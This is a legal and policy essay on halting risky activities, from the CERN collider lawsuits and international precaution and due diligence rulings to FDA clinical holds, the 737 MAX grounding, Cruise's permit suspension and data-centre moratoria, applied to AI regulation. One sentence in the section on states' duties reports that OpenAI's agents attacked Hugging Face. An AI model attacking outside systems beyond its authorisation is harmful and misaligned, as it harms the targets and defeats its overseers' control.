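In March 2008 Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, and Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, sued US agencies and CERN in Hawaii. They argued that the United States should have written an environmental impact statement because it had helped pay for the collider. Conflict of Laws' *Jurisdiction to prevent the end of the world* reports that they also relied on the European precautionary principle. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the claim against the US agencies on 26 September in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008). The United States had contributed about $531 million,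 less than 10 percent of the cost, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009). Judge Helen Gillmor held that this was not enough involvement for NEPA to apply. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she thought it belonged in politics.

The appeal failed in August 2010, when the Ninth Circuit held in *Luis Sancho, et al v US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that Wagner had no standing because he had shown only a "speculative fear of future harm" and not a credible threat. The judges added that the United States was only an observer at CERN and did not control it, so the lack of an American impact statement would not cause the destruction of the Earth. In a brief for a group of physicists, including two Nobel laureates, the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) had similarly argued that withdrawing the American money would not halt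 the project.

Even a victory would have brought only a pause while officials wrote the statement. The collider had already broken down nine days after it started, a week before Gillmor's ruling, and it stayed off for more than a year.

In Germany, a woman argued that the state's duty to protect life obliged the government to use its membership of CERN to prevent the collider from running at full power. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up her complaint in February 2010. It held that she had to engage with the scientists' safety arguments and explain coherently how the experiments could cause the disaster she feared, and that general distrust of modern physics was not enough. The court applied this requirement despite the size of the feared harm, because otherwise opponents could stop any research project by issuing a suitable warning.

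Requiring a coherent explanation handles claims of enormous harm better than a test of likelihood does. A claimant with a coherent explanation could pass even with a 1 percent chance of being right, but merely describing a bigger catastrophe would not be enough. But this approach requires judges to be able to tell whether an explanation is coherent.

Opponents also asked the European Court of Human Rights for interim measures in a case against Austria, another member of CERN. Johnson reports that the court refused in August 2008 with a short e-mail that gave no reasons.

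### Johnson's proposal: examine the experts

Johnson, a law professor, worried that no court would ever examine the evidence on whether the collider could destroy the Earth, although he did not expect that to happen. He identified two obstacles to court review.

The judge may have no legal wrong to prevent. CERN was not breaking any safety rule by switching on its machine, and American courts rarely stop conduct that is merely careless before anyone has been hurt. Johnson argues that courts can intervene this early when lives are at risk, and cites the Kentucky mine. Claimants who sued AI developers in the autumn of 2026 also had to identify a legal wrong.

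The judge also cannot check the physics. American judges normally screen expert evidence by asking, among other things, whether a theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether the field accepts it. Here, testing the theory meant running the experiment. Johnson gave little weight to wide acceptance because the whole field wanted the experiment to go ahead.

Johnson therefore proposes that judges examine what they do understand, which is how people and organisations make mistakes. He suggests looking at four things.

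- **The age of the theory.** In 1999 physicists said that colliders could not make black holes. By 2001 new theories suggested that they might. In 2003 the scientists relied on the black holes evaporating, but in 2004 a leading theorist questioned this. The white dwarf argument was only months old when the collider started.
- **Possible errors in the work.** The argument depended on observations of eight stars, and for five of them the safety paper cited a single source. Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent had earlier found serious mistakes in two safety studies of the Long Island collider. The authors of one had described a risk of up to one in 5,000 as leaving a comfortable margin.
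- **Pressure to agree.** Scientists who have spent their careers on a project may dismiss warnings without meaning to, and colleagues who have doubts may keep quiet. Investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as falling foam for the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*.
- **Conflicts of interest.** All the authors of the main 2008 safety reports had ties to CERN. Johnson points out that it would be a scandal if a drug company relied on a safety panel made up of its own employees.

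A judge could investigate these questions by ordering CERN to hand over documents and by having lawyers question its scientists under oath.

Johnson supports his point about errors with a calculation by three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. An expert's estimate of a risk is correct only if the expert's argument is sound. The full risk is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

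Suppose an expert puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the expert's argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in 1,000. The total risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the expert's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. The philosophers note that journals retract at least 6.3 of every 100,000 life sciences papers, so a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw is not far-fetched.

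### Objections to the proposal

The weak point in this calculation is the one-in-1,000 figure for the risk if the argument is flawed, because nobody knows how to estimate that risk. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not show that it is dangerous. If the white dwarf argument failed, black holes might still be impossible to make, or they might evaporate. The calculation is a good reason to distrust extremely small risk estimates, but it does not give a judge a number to use instead.

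Nearly every large project would also do badly on Johnson's questions. The people who understand a new technology usually work on it, and most organisations put some pressure on their members to agree. Johnson recognises that too much scepticism about scientific theories would allow a court to stop any experiment, and the same is true of too much scepticism about scientists. His approach would be most useful for comparing projects, such as an AI developer that lets outsiders test its models and one that does not.

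It is also too slow for an urgent request. Johnson notes that a court may hear an application for a preliminary injunction ten days after the defendant receives notice. Questioning scientists under oath about their workplace takes months. Scientists who know that lawyers will later read their e-mails may also stop writing down their doubts, which would make the project less safe.

The biggest legal problem is *Winter*, which requires an applicant to show that irreparable harm is likely. Johnson relies on the serious-questions test as it stood before that decision. He himself considers the disaster very unlikely, and an applicant who agreed with him could not meet the *Winter* requirement, however badly CERN had organised its safety review.

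His questions may be more useful for deciding who should examine the evidence than for deciding whether to order a halt. American judges can appoint their own experts, though the judge in the hydrogen bomb case chose not to. The physicist Francesco Calogero suggested asking one team to assess the danger objectively and another to try to prove it was real. Kent wanted people with no stake in an experiment to debate its risks, and society to agree on an acceptable level, well before the experiment began, but CERN had already built the collider by the time the lawsuits reached court.

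## 2010 to 2025: the duty of states to monitor and to act under scientific uncertainty

International law also imposes duties on governments that are meant to address some risks before a dispute reaches court. These duties grew out of an old rule that a state must not let people use its territory to harm its neighbours.

At first the rule was mainly useful after damage had happened. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, had drifted across the border and damaged crops and forests in Washington State. As the ICJ recounts in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), arbitrators held in 1941 that no state may permit such injury, but only where the case was serious and there was "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. In 1949, in a case about mines that had blown up British warships off Albania, the Court stated the rule more broadly,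 holding that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Neither ruling established what a government must do about harm it only suspected.

### Principle 15 and its readings

In 1992 governments adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration* on environment and development. Principle 2 makes states responsible for ensuring that activities they control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond national jurisdiction, such as the high seas. Under Principle 15, which applies the precautionary principle to the environment, scientific uncertainty does not excuse delaying cost-effective measures. GDRC's commentary, *The Rio Declaration*, describes this as the first global codification of the precautionary approach.

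Lawyers disagree about how much the precautionary principle demands. On the weak reading, it only permits a government to act before the evidence is clear, which is useful if someone challenges the measure. Article 5.7 of the WTO's sanitary agreement gives such permission. On the strong reading, the principle requires the government to act. Druzin and colleagues cite Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge of the ICJ, who thought the principle could oblige states to act as well as justify their actions.

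An even stronger version reverses the burden of proof, so an activity may not begin until its supporters have shown it is safe. The UN General Assembly came close to this in its non-binding 1982 World Charter for Nature, which says that where people do not fully understand the potential adverse effects, "the activities should not proceed".

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Governments still choose which measures to take, within their capabilities and with attention to cost.

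### Hungary's halt on the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a joint system of dams on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and later abandoned it, fearing damage to Budapest's water supply and to wetlands along the river. It argued that a state of necessity excused it from the treaty. That defence lets a state break an obligation only if there is no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.

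The ICJ decided in 1997, by 14 votes to 1, that Hungary had not been entitled to stop work. The judges accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but held that Hungary had to show that the peril was already established in 1989, not merely that it was possible. A distant peril can count as imminent, but only if it is certain to happen. The dangers Hungary described were long-term and uncertain, and it could have dealt with them in other ways, such as treating the water.

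This test is much harder to meet than the one for provisional measures, and it should be, because a state that relies on necessity has broken its promise without asking a court first. A government that halts AI training on its own territory would rarely need the defence, because it has usually not promised anyone that the training can go ahead. It might need the defence if the halt breached a trade or investment treaty that had no suitable exception.

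The *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* judgment also helped those who want projects reviewed. The Court held that states must take new environmental standards into account when they plan new activities and when they continue existing ones. It told Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited Czechoslovakia's part of the project, to look again at the environmental effects of the Gabčíkovo power plant. A government therefore cannot rely indefinitely on an assessment that was adequate when the project began.

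### Pulp Mills: assess first, then monitor

The ICJ gave its final judgment on Uruguay's pulp mills in April 2010, four years after refusing to suspend their construction. It held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment when a proposed industrial activity could cause significant harm across a border, in particular to a shared resource. Each state decides what the assessment must contain, but must complete it before the project goes ahead. Once operations begin, it must monitor the project's effects continuously for the life of the project.

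The judges derived this duty from due diligence. A state has to use all the means at its disposal to prevent significant damage to its neighbours, and a state that authorises a risky plant without studying it has not done so. Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so a state does not breach it merely because an accident happens. But the state must pass good laws, enforce them and supervise the companies.

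Uruguay also had a duty to wait. A river treaty required it to notify a joint commission of its plans and, if Argentina objected, to negotiate. The Court held that Uruguay could not authorise or build the mills while this procedure was under way, and that it broke the treaty by authorising them too early. This temporary halt ended when the negotiations failed. Uruguay was then free to build without Argentina's agreement, even while Argentina's lawsuit continued.

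Argentina's other claims mostly failed. It argued that the precautionary approach required Uruguay to prove the mill harmless. The Court answered that precaution might help it interpret the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. Argentina had not shown that the mill was harming the river, and the Court refused to order it dismantled. The Court considered it a sufficient remedy to find that Uruguay had broken the procedure. A state that skips a required consultation may therefore be able to keep what it built.

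In 2015 the Court ruled that the duty to assess covers any proposed activity that may cause significant environmental harm across a border, not only industrial activities. The state must first check whether such a risk exists, and needs a full assessment only if it does. The Court found that Costa Rica had breached this duty by building a road along a river on its border with Nicaragua without an assessment. An AI training run would therefore not have to count as an industrial activity for the duty to apply, but the duty still covers only environmental harm.

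### Precaution becomes part of due diligence

A company may explore the deep seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, which was sponsoring a company, wanted to know how much liability it would face for damage the company caused. The International Seabed Authority put the question to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

The chamber answered in February 2011 that a sponsoring state must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage by its contractor. This duty applies even when the scientific evidence is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A state that disregards those indications fails in its due diligence.

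The chamber made precaution part of the duty of due diligence that states already had, which made it much harder for governments to dismiss precaution as an aspiration. It therefore did not have to decide whether the precautionary principle was itself a rule of customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states because they generally follow it and accept it as law, but it observed a trend in that direction. The chamber also held that due diligence can become more demanding as knowledge improves and that riskier activities require more care.

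A group of small island states then asked ITLOS what the Convention on the Law of the Sea requires of governments on climate change. Small island states had argued for precaution since negotiations in the early 1990s, when the science was less settled. Druzin and colleagues quote Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, who said in 1991 of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

In its opinion of May 2024, ITLOS held that greenhouse gases from human activity pollute the sea and that states must act against them without waiting for scientific certainty. The judges thought precaution all the more necessary because the damage could be serious and irreversible. They said that risk should be judged by the probability of the harm together with its severity, so an unlikely harm can require precautions if it would be very large. This avoids the difficulty with the American test for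 a preliminary injunction, which requires irreparable harm to be likely.

### The climate opinion of 2025

The UN General Assembly had asked the ICJ a broader question about climate change, and the Court answered on 23 July 2025. According to the American Society of International Law, this was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's history. Advisory opinions are not binding, but they set out what the Court thinks the law already requires.

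The judges held that the duty to prevent environmental harm applies to global problems, including harm that builds up from the acts of many states and companies. They rejected some governments' argument that it covers only direct damage across a border, like the fumes from Trail. A state is responsible if it fails to regulate a private company with due diligence, but not for every tonne the company emits. It can breach this duty even if nobody proves that it caused a particular loss, though an injured state needs that proof to claim compensation. Any state may complain of a breach, because all states have an interest in protecting the atmosphere and the high seas.

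The opinion does not set out a ladder of evidence, but the Court's reasoning supports roughly these steps:

| What is known | What a government must do |
|---|---|
| Little or nothing | Actively look for the information it needs to judge how probable and how serious the harm is |
| Plausible indications of a risk | Take the risk into account, and not delay prevention because the science is uncertain |
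| Reliable evidence of a risk of significant harm | Take appropriate measures, assess proposed activities and, where necessary, notify and consult other states |
| Recognised scientific evidence that significant harm is highly probable | Meet a more demanding standard in its rules, enforcement and supervision |

A government's duty also depends on its capabilities. A rich state with strong institutions has to do more than a poor one, and a state that cannot obtain or use the relevant science may be excused. The Court expects states to use technology that reduces the risk if it is readily available. Even non-binding standards can matter, because they help show what a careful government would do. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, summarises the duty on climate change as a duty to act with due diligence and do the utmost to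 reduce the harm.

### When the duty requires a halt

None of these rulings automatically requires a state to halt an activity once the evidence reaches a given level. Due diligence usually lets governments choose their measures, and they may prefer to test, license or supervise the activity. Even on climate change, where the ICJ called the risk "indisputably established", it did not order states to stop producing fossil fuels. It held that a state may breach international law by failing to protect the climate, including by granting exploration licences or subsidies.

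A duty to halt can still arise indirectly. If an activity needs an impact assessment, the state cannot properly let it begin until the assessment is finished, which resembles a temporary halt. A treaty may add a waiting period for consultation, as the one in *Pulp Mills* did. If a state is already breaching its duty, it has to end the breach, which may mean withdrawing a permit.

By the same reasoning, a state would also have to stop an activity if the danger were great enough and nothing less would be a reasonable response. That would be hard to prove, because the government could point to other safeguards it had not yet tried. These duties are useful because they make a government look for danger early, and what it finds may justify a halt under national law.

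### The claim that states must already regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues apply this law to the possibility that AI will cause human extinction. They distinguish dangers that scientists agree exist, dangers whose probability is unclear, and dangers whose existence scientists dispute. They put extinction by AI in the last group and argue that precaution still applies to it.

Druzin and colleagues then turn to the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats, including threats from private companies, as well as to refrain from killing them arbitrarily. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty of protection to dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. It requires governments to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of such activities. Druzin and colleagues conclude that governments must do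 something similar for AI. The human rights route has a practical advantage because several international bodies can already hear complaints from individuals, whereas only states can sue at the ICJ.

The duty to prevent cross-border harm would be fairly easy to connect to AI. A model available over the internet works in almost every country, and a virus or cyberattack designed with its help may also cross borders. The harm would often depend on a criminal elsewhere, which makes it difficult to blame the developer's home state. But the 2025 opinion reduces this obstacle, because a state can be at fault for poor regulation before anyone traces a particular injury to it.

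The evidence is strong enough for the lower steps of the table. Many AI researchers take the risk of catastrophe seriously, and OpenAI's agents have already attacked Hugging Face. A government that ignored all this would have trouble showing that it had taken plausible indications of risk into account. But the incident is weak evidence about the probability of extinction. The ICJ's stringent standard for climate change also rested on decades of research and a broad scientific consensus, and there is no such consensus about extinction from AI. The case would be stronger for a more limited danger, such as large cyberattacks on other countries, because the evidence for it is better.

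It is less clear that the environmental rules apply to other kinds of harm. Nearly all the rulings in this line concern harm to the environment, which would not include an attack on a bank's computers. Druzin and colleagues point out that the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns, and that governments and courts have extended precaution to public health. But a rule made to protect people from pollution does not necessarily protect them from other dangers. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body thought that the precautionary principle still awaited authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law, and some scholars still confine it to the environment. The rule from the Albanian mines case is not limited to environmental harm, but it applies to what a state knowingly allows, so it is weaker where the danger is uncertain.

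The right to life is a better basis, since it covers threats of any kind, but the precedents don't fully support the argument. In the waste site case, experts had warned the Turkish authorities about an explosion two years before it killed people. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, recognises a duty to protect life from reasonably foreseeable threats, but its explicit endorsement of precaution concerns the environment. Druzin and colleagues also rely on the Committee's 2022 decision about Australian islanders threatened by rising seas over the next 10 to 15 years. The Committee considered that threat but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act, and a government could make the same argument about AI.

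The claim that precaution is independently binding has only partial support. In 2006 the WTO panel in *EC-Biotech* found no authoritative decision by an international court that recognised the principle as general or customary law. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber saw a trend towards recognising it as customary law. In 2025 the ICJ listed the duty to prevent significant environmental harm as customary law, but classed precaution as a guiding principle that helps determine what the duty requires. This distinction hardly matters for pollution, where states must apply precaution to meet the duty, but it matters for AI because precaution alone may not create a duty where no other rule applies.

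Druzin and colleagues also want AI developers to prove that their products are safe before selling them, since the developers have most of the information. They acknowledge that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse it in *Pulp Mills*.

Existing law therefore gives good reasons to think that a state hosting AI developers must investigate serious risks and supervise the companies. The argument that it must prevent extinction in particular is more speculative. The argument for a duty to halt training is weaker still, and Druzin and colleagues do not make it. They leave open what form regulation should take.

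### Whether precaution forbids itself

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in 2005 that a strong version of it would be paralysing because regulation has dangers of its own. If the possibility of serious harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both the risky activity and halting it.

Principle 15 avoids the contradiction because it only prevents a government from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. It does not forbid an activity merely because the risks are uncertain. This makes the principle consistent but less useful, since the government still has to decide which risk is worse.

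Sunstein offers more guidance for extreme cases. Where people face a possible catastrophe and cannot estimate its probability, he accepts a precautionary rule, which he calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. He supports a large margin of safety but wants regulators to use the cheapest effective means. Druzin and colleagues use this principle to justify regulating AI. The principle does not automatically justify a halt, because mandatory testing or outside supervision might reduce the risk at a lower cost. It also helps less if halting and continuing might both end in catastrophe, for example if someone argues that only advanced AI could stop a future pandemic. The regulator would then have to compare the evidence for each catastrophe.

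Another objection, from the law professor John McGinnis, is that governments should postpone regulation aimed at preventing extinction until they know more. Waiting would be sensible if the knowledge would arrive in time without government action, but a government that does not require tests may learn little by waiting. The ICJ's requirement that states actively seek information answers this objection well, at least for the risks it covers, and a government can begin to meet that requirement without halting AI training or deployment.

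### A treaty that mentions a moratorium

In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Under Article 16(4), each party must assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

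The article obliges a government to consider a halt, but not to impose one. The government itself decides whether a use is incompatible, and even then it can choose a milder measure. But the article is more specific than the general duty of due diligence, because a party that finds such a use would have to be able to show that it considered stopping it.

The article has little effect on training because the convention generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security.

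The treaty takes effect about three months after five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Canada, Israel and Japan among them. The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but its ratification does not count towards the three because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. After Albania signed, the Dutch database still gave no date for the convention to take effect for the EU.

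## 2014 to 2023: regulators suspend experiments, aircraft and driverless cars

A regulator's suspension order can stop a dangerous domestic activity faster than a lawsuit because it doesn't require a trial first. US drug regulation has one of the most detailed procedures for issuing these orders.

### The clinical hold

Anyone who wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug (IND) application, with the results of earlier tests and a plan for the trial. The applicant, called the sponsor, may begin after 30 days unless the FDA issues a clinical hold, which can also suspend a trial already under way. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the sponsor of a suspended trial must stop recruiting patients and normally take existing ones off the drug, unless the FDA lets them continue for their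 own safety.

The FDA can put an early trial on hold for any of these reasons:

- the trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the researchers are not qualified to run it;
- the brochure that informs the researchers about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
- the application does not contain enough information to assess the risks;
- the drug is for a life-threatening disease, and the trial excludes men or women who could have children because it might harm their fertility or offspring.

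In later trials, which test whether the drug works, the FDA can also object that the design is clearly too poor to answer that question.

The fourth reason puts the burden of proof on the sponsor, because the FDA can order a hold without showing that the drug is dangerous.

The procedure has a fixed sequence:

1. The FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk.
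2. If that fails, a division director at the FDA, or someone acting for the director, orders the hold, by telephone if necessary.
3. The FDA explains its reasons in writing within 30 days.
4. The sponsor sends a complete response that deals with every deficiency.
5. The FDA answers within 30 days of receiving it.
6. The trial resumes only when the FDA tells the sponsor that it may.

The FDA is required by statute to answer within 30 days, but if it misses the deadline, the hold stays in place. So although a new trial can begin if the FDA does not respond, a suspended trial cannot resume. A sponsor that disagrees can ask for reconsideration. A hold has no maximum length, and the FDA may declare an application inactive once all the trials under it have been on hold for a year.

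### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research, in the sense used here, makes a pathogen better at causing disease or at spreading. Scientists do it to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic, but an enhanced virus could escape from the laboratory. Federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and avian flu, which raised doubts about safety even at high-security sites (Steenhuysen, 2017, *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*).

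On 17 October 2014 the U.S. government stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). It acted through research funding, as it had after the recombinant DNA pause of the 1970s. It could only encourage researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could make an exception if the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

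The funding pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. Officials allowed six months for expert advice and three months to write the policy, and aimed to finish in less than a year, but the process took 38 months. The NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, the same day the US health department began requiring a special review of such projects before funding them. Officials had by then agreed on how to decide which experiments to fund, but had not found that the experiments were safe.

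President Trump ordered a similar halt in May 2025. The order suspended federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research within the United States only until a new policy was ready, as Renz (2026) points out in *Gain-of-Function Is Back*, a partisan critique of the administration's policy. The White House science office had 120 days to write the new policy, but the government did not publish it until 28 July 2026, almost 15 months after the order.

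This time the new policy made much of the halt permanent. It forbids federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Borderline projects can still receive money after a review that includes an independent body. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the case-by-case review because no list can anticipate every experiment. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will make the rules less clear.

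### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the design, left the model in service. According to Business Jet Traveler, the FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November about a flight-control system that could force the aircraft into a dive if a sensor gave false readings.

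On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. EASA's *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019) states that the European regulator grounded the aircraft two days later, although investigators were still looking for the exact causes. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reports that the FAA had continued to vouch for the aircraft while dozens of countries grounded it. On 13 March Boeing recommended a grounding, though it said it still had full confidence in the aircraft, and the FAA ordered one.

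The FAA can issue an order that takes effect immediately if it decides there is an air safety emergency. Its 2019 order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes*, cites wreckage and satellite data showing similarities between the two crashes, which suggested "the possibility of a shared cause". An American court would not normally grant a preliminary injunction because of a possibility, although these crashes had already killed 346 people.

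The order barred US airlines from flying the 737 MAX anywhere and everyone else from flying it in the United States. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The FAA could permit flights without passengers for testing and repairs, which let Boeing work on a fix. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate.

The grounding had no end date, but the statute required the FAA to immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) states that the agency found that the crashes had a common cause and that other aircraft of the same design were likely to have the same fault. The FAA proposed corrections for public comment in August 2020 and approved a revised design on 17 November. It began to lift the order the next day, 20 months after the grounding.

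Even then, an aircraft could not carry passengers until its operator had made the changes and given its pilots new training. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, the operator also had to test the sensors and make a readiness flight. The fleet therefore returned to service one aircraft at a time.

### Cruise's driverless cars

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On 2 October 2023 a vehicle hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. Its software then started to pull the car over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

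The next day Cruise showed the department a video. According to the California DMV (2023), the footage ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. Cruise said at the time that it had shown the full video. The department learned about the movement from another government agency, received the missing footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

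The department gave two main reasons. It thought the cars might not respond safely to an accident involving a pedestrian. It also found that withholding the information was itself an unreasonable risk to the public, because officials could not assess the cars properly. A regulator can use this second reason without proving a defect in the software, which would help when an AI developer holds most of the evidence about its model. FDA's draft guidance *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2002) similarly described suspending trials after a researcher submitted false information, when necessary to protect patients.

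The car in the accident was operating under Cruise's deployment permit, but the department also suspended the permit for driverless testing because the test cars might have the same fault. This was reasonable if both sets of cars used similar software. In 2010, a judge rejected similar reasoning about drilling rigs, but the rigs belonged to different companies and had different equipment. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a serious fault in one is a good reason to stop all of them, at least where people use them in similar ways.

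The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise had to satisfy the department that it had fixed the problems, but could keep testing with a human safety driver. Within days, Cruise stopped running driverless cars nationwide. In December 2024 General Motors ended its funding for the taxi business, citing cost and competition, and Cruise never got its California driverless permits back.

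### How the halts compare

| | Virus research, 2014 | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Cruise, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Safety breaches at federal laboratories | Two crashes that killed 346 people | A pedestrian's injury and missing video footage |
| Speed | Months after the breaches became public | Three days after the second crash | 22 days after the accident, 11 days after the DMV received the full video |
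| What stopped | New federal funding for certain experiments | Passenger flights | Driverless operation, but not testing with a safety driver |
| Exit condition | A new government policy | Repairs, checks and pilot training | Proof that Cruise had corrected the problems |
| Length | 38 months | 20 months | Never lifted |

Boeing had a specific fault to repair and a strong financial reason to hurry. The dispute over the virus research was about how much risk was acceptable, so the researchers had no such fault to repair, and only the government could end the pause. A halt on an AI model might be short if the model had failed a particular test that it could later pass. A halt on a whole class of models over capabilities they might develop would be more like the virus pause, and its deadline would be just as easy to miss.

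All three halts followed accidents. The clinical hold is different because the FDA can stop a trial before anyone has taken the drug.

### The right to a prompt hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government to take someone's property without due process of law, and courts treat many licences as property for this purpose. The holder is normally entitled to a hearing before the government takes a licence away. The Supreme Court allows an exception in emergencies, and in 1908 it ruled that officials in Chicago could seize and destroy spoiled food before giving the owner a hearing.

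The exception only delays the hearing. In a 1979 case, New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing but had violated the Constitution by not guaranteeing him a prompt one afterwards. In 1988 the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on a bank president's suspension, partly because a grand jury had already charged him with a crime.

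Cruise had 60 days to demand a hearing, but the suspension would have continued in the meantime. People with a substantial interest in the FAA's order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. Both regulators published their reasons, so a challenger knew what to argue against. A hearing helps a challenger much less if the government keeps its evidence secret. A hearing may also come too late to help an AI developer, whose model could lose its lead over competitors in 90 days.

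Firms affected by a statutory moratorium do not normally have a right to individual hearings, because the moratorium is a general rule and not a decision about one firm. They can still challenge the statute in court or demand compensation.

### Who pays for a halt: *Tahoe-Sierra*

The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a regulation that permanently deprives land of all economic use normally requires compensation. Landowners at Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border, wanted the same rule for temporary bans.

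New buildings had been sending more nutrients into the lake, which fed algae and clouded its clear water. To give itself time to write a plan, the regional planning agency imposed two consecutive moratoria, which stopped virtually all building on a large part of the land for 32 months, from August 1981 to April 1984.

In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against the landowners, holding that a moratorium is not automatically a taking, even if it stops all economic use of the land while it lasts. The majority reasoned that land recovers its value when the ban ends. It also reasoned that if officials had to pay for every delay, they might rush their plans or abandon moratoria, and owners would hurry to build before the rules changed.

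Under the decision, a government may still have to compensate owners for a moratorium. Courts must look at the circumstances, including the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the nature of the government's action. The Lake Tahoe owners had chosen not to argue their case on this basis. The Court also said that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism", though it accepted the trial judge's finding that 32 months was not unreasonable here.

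Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented. He counted the halt to building as almost six years long, because a court order had continued it after the moratoria ended, and noted that the supposedly permanent ban in the 1992 case had lasted less than two years. In his view, a government that stops all use of land for years has done much the same as leasing it, which it would have to pay for.

The majority's reasoning fits AI less well than land. A 32-month halt leaves a vacant lot unchanged, but in that time an AI model may become obsolete and the processors that trained it may lose much of their value. An AI developer halted for that long would have a stronger argument for compensation than the Lake Tahoe owners had. The government could answer that the company was free to use its processors for other work, and that a general halt had not singled it out.

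### Data-centre moratoria

Since late 2025 many American communities have tried to stop construction of data centres, where companies train and run AI models. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) counts 14 states that had considered a moratorium by June 2026. Maine's legislature was the first to pass one, covering data centres of more than 20 megawatts until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it in April.

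Opponents then turned to local votes. In June Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business's *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, and National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that they favoured new limits or requirements in 40. Many measures capped a project's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Some imposed short moratoria, such as 180 days, while officials wrote new rules. A much stricter Kansas measure, described in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

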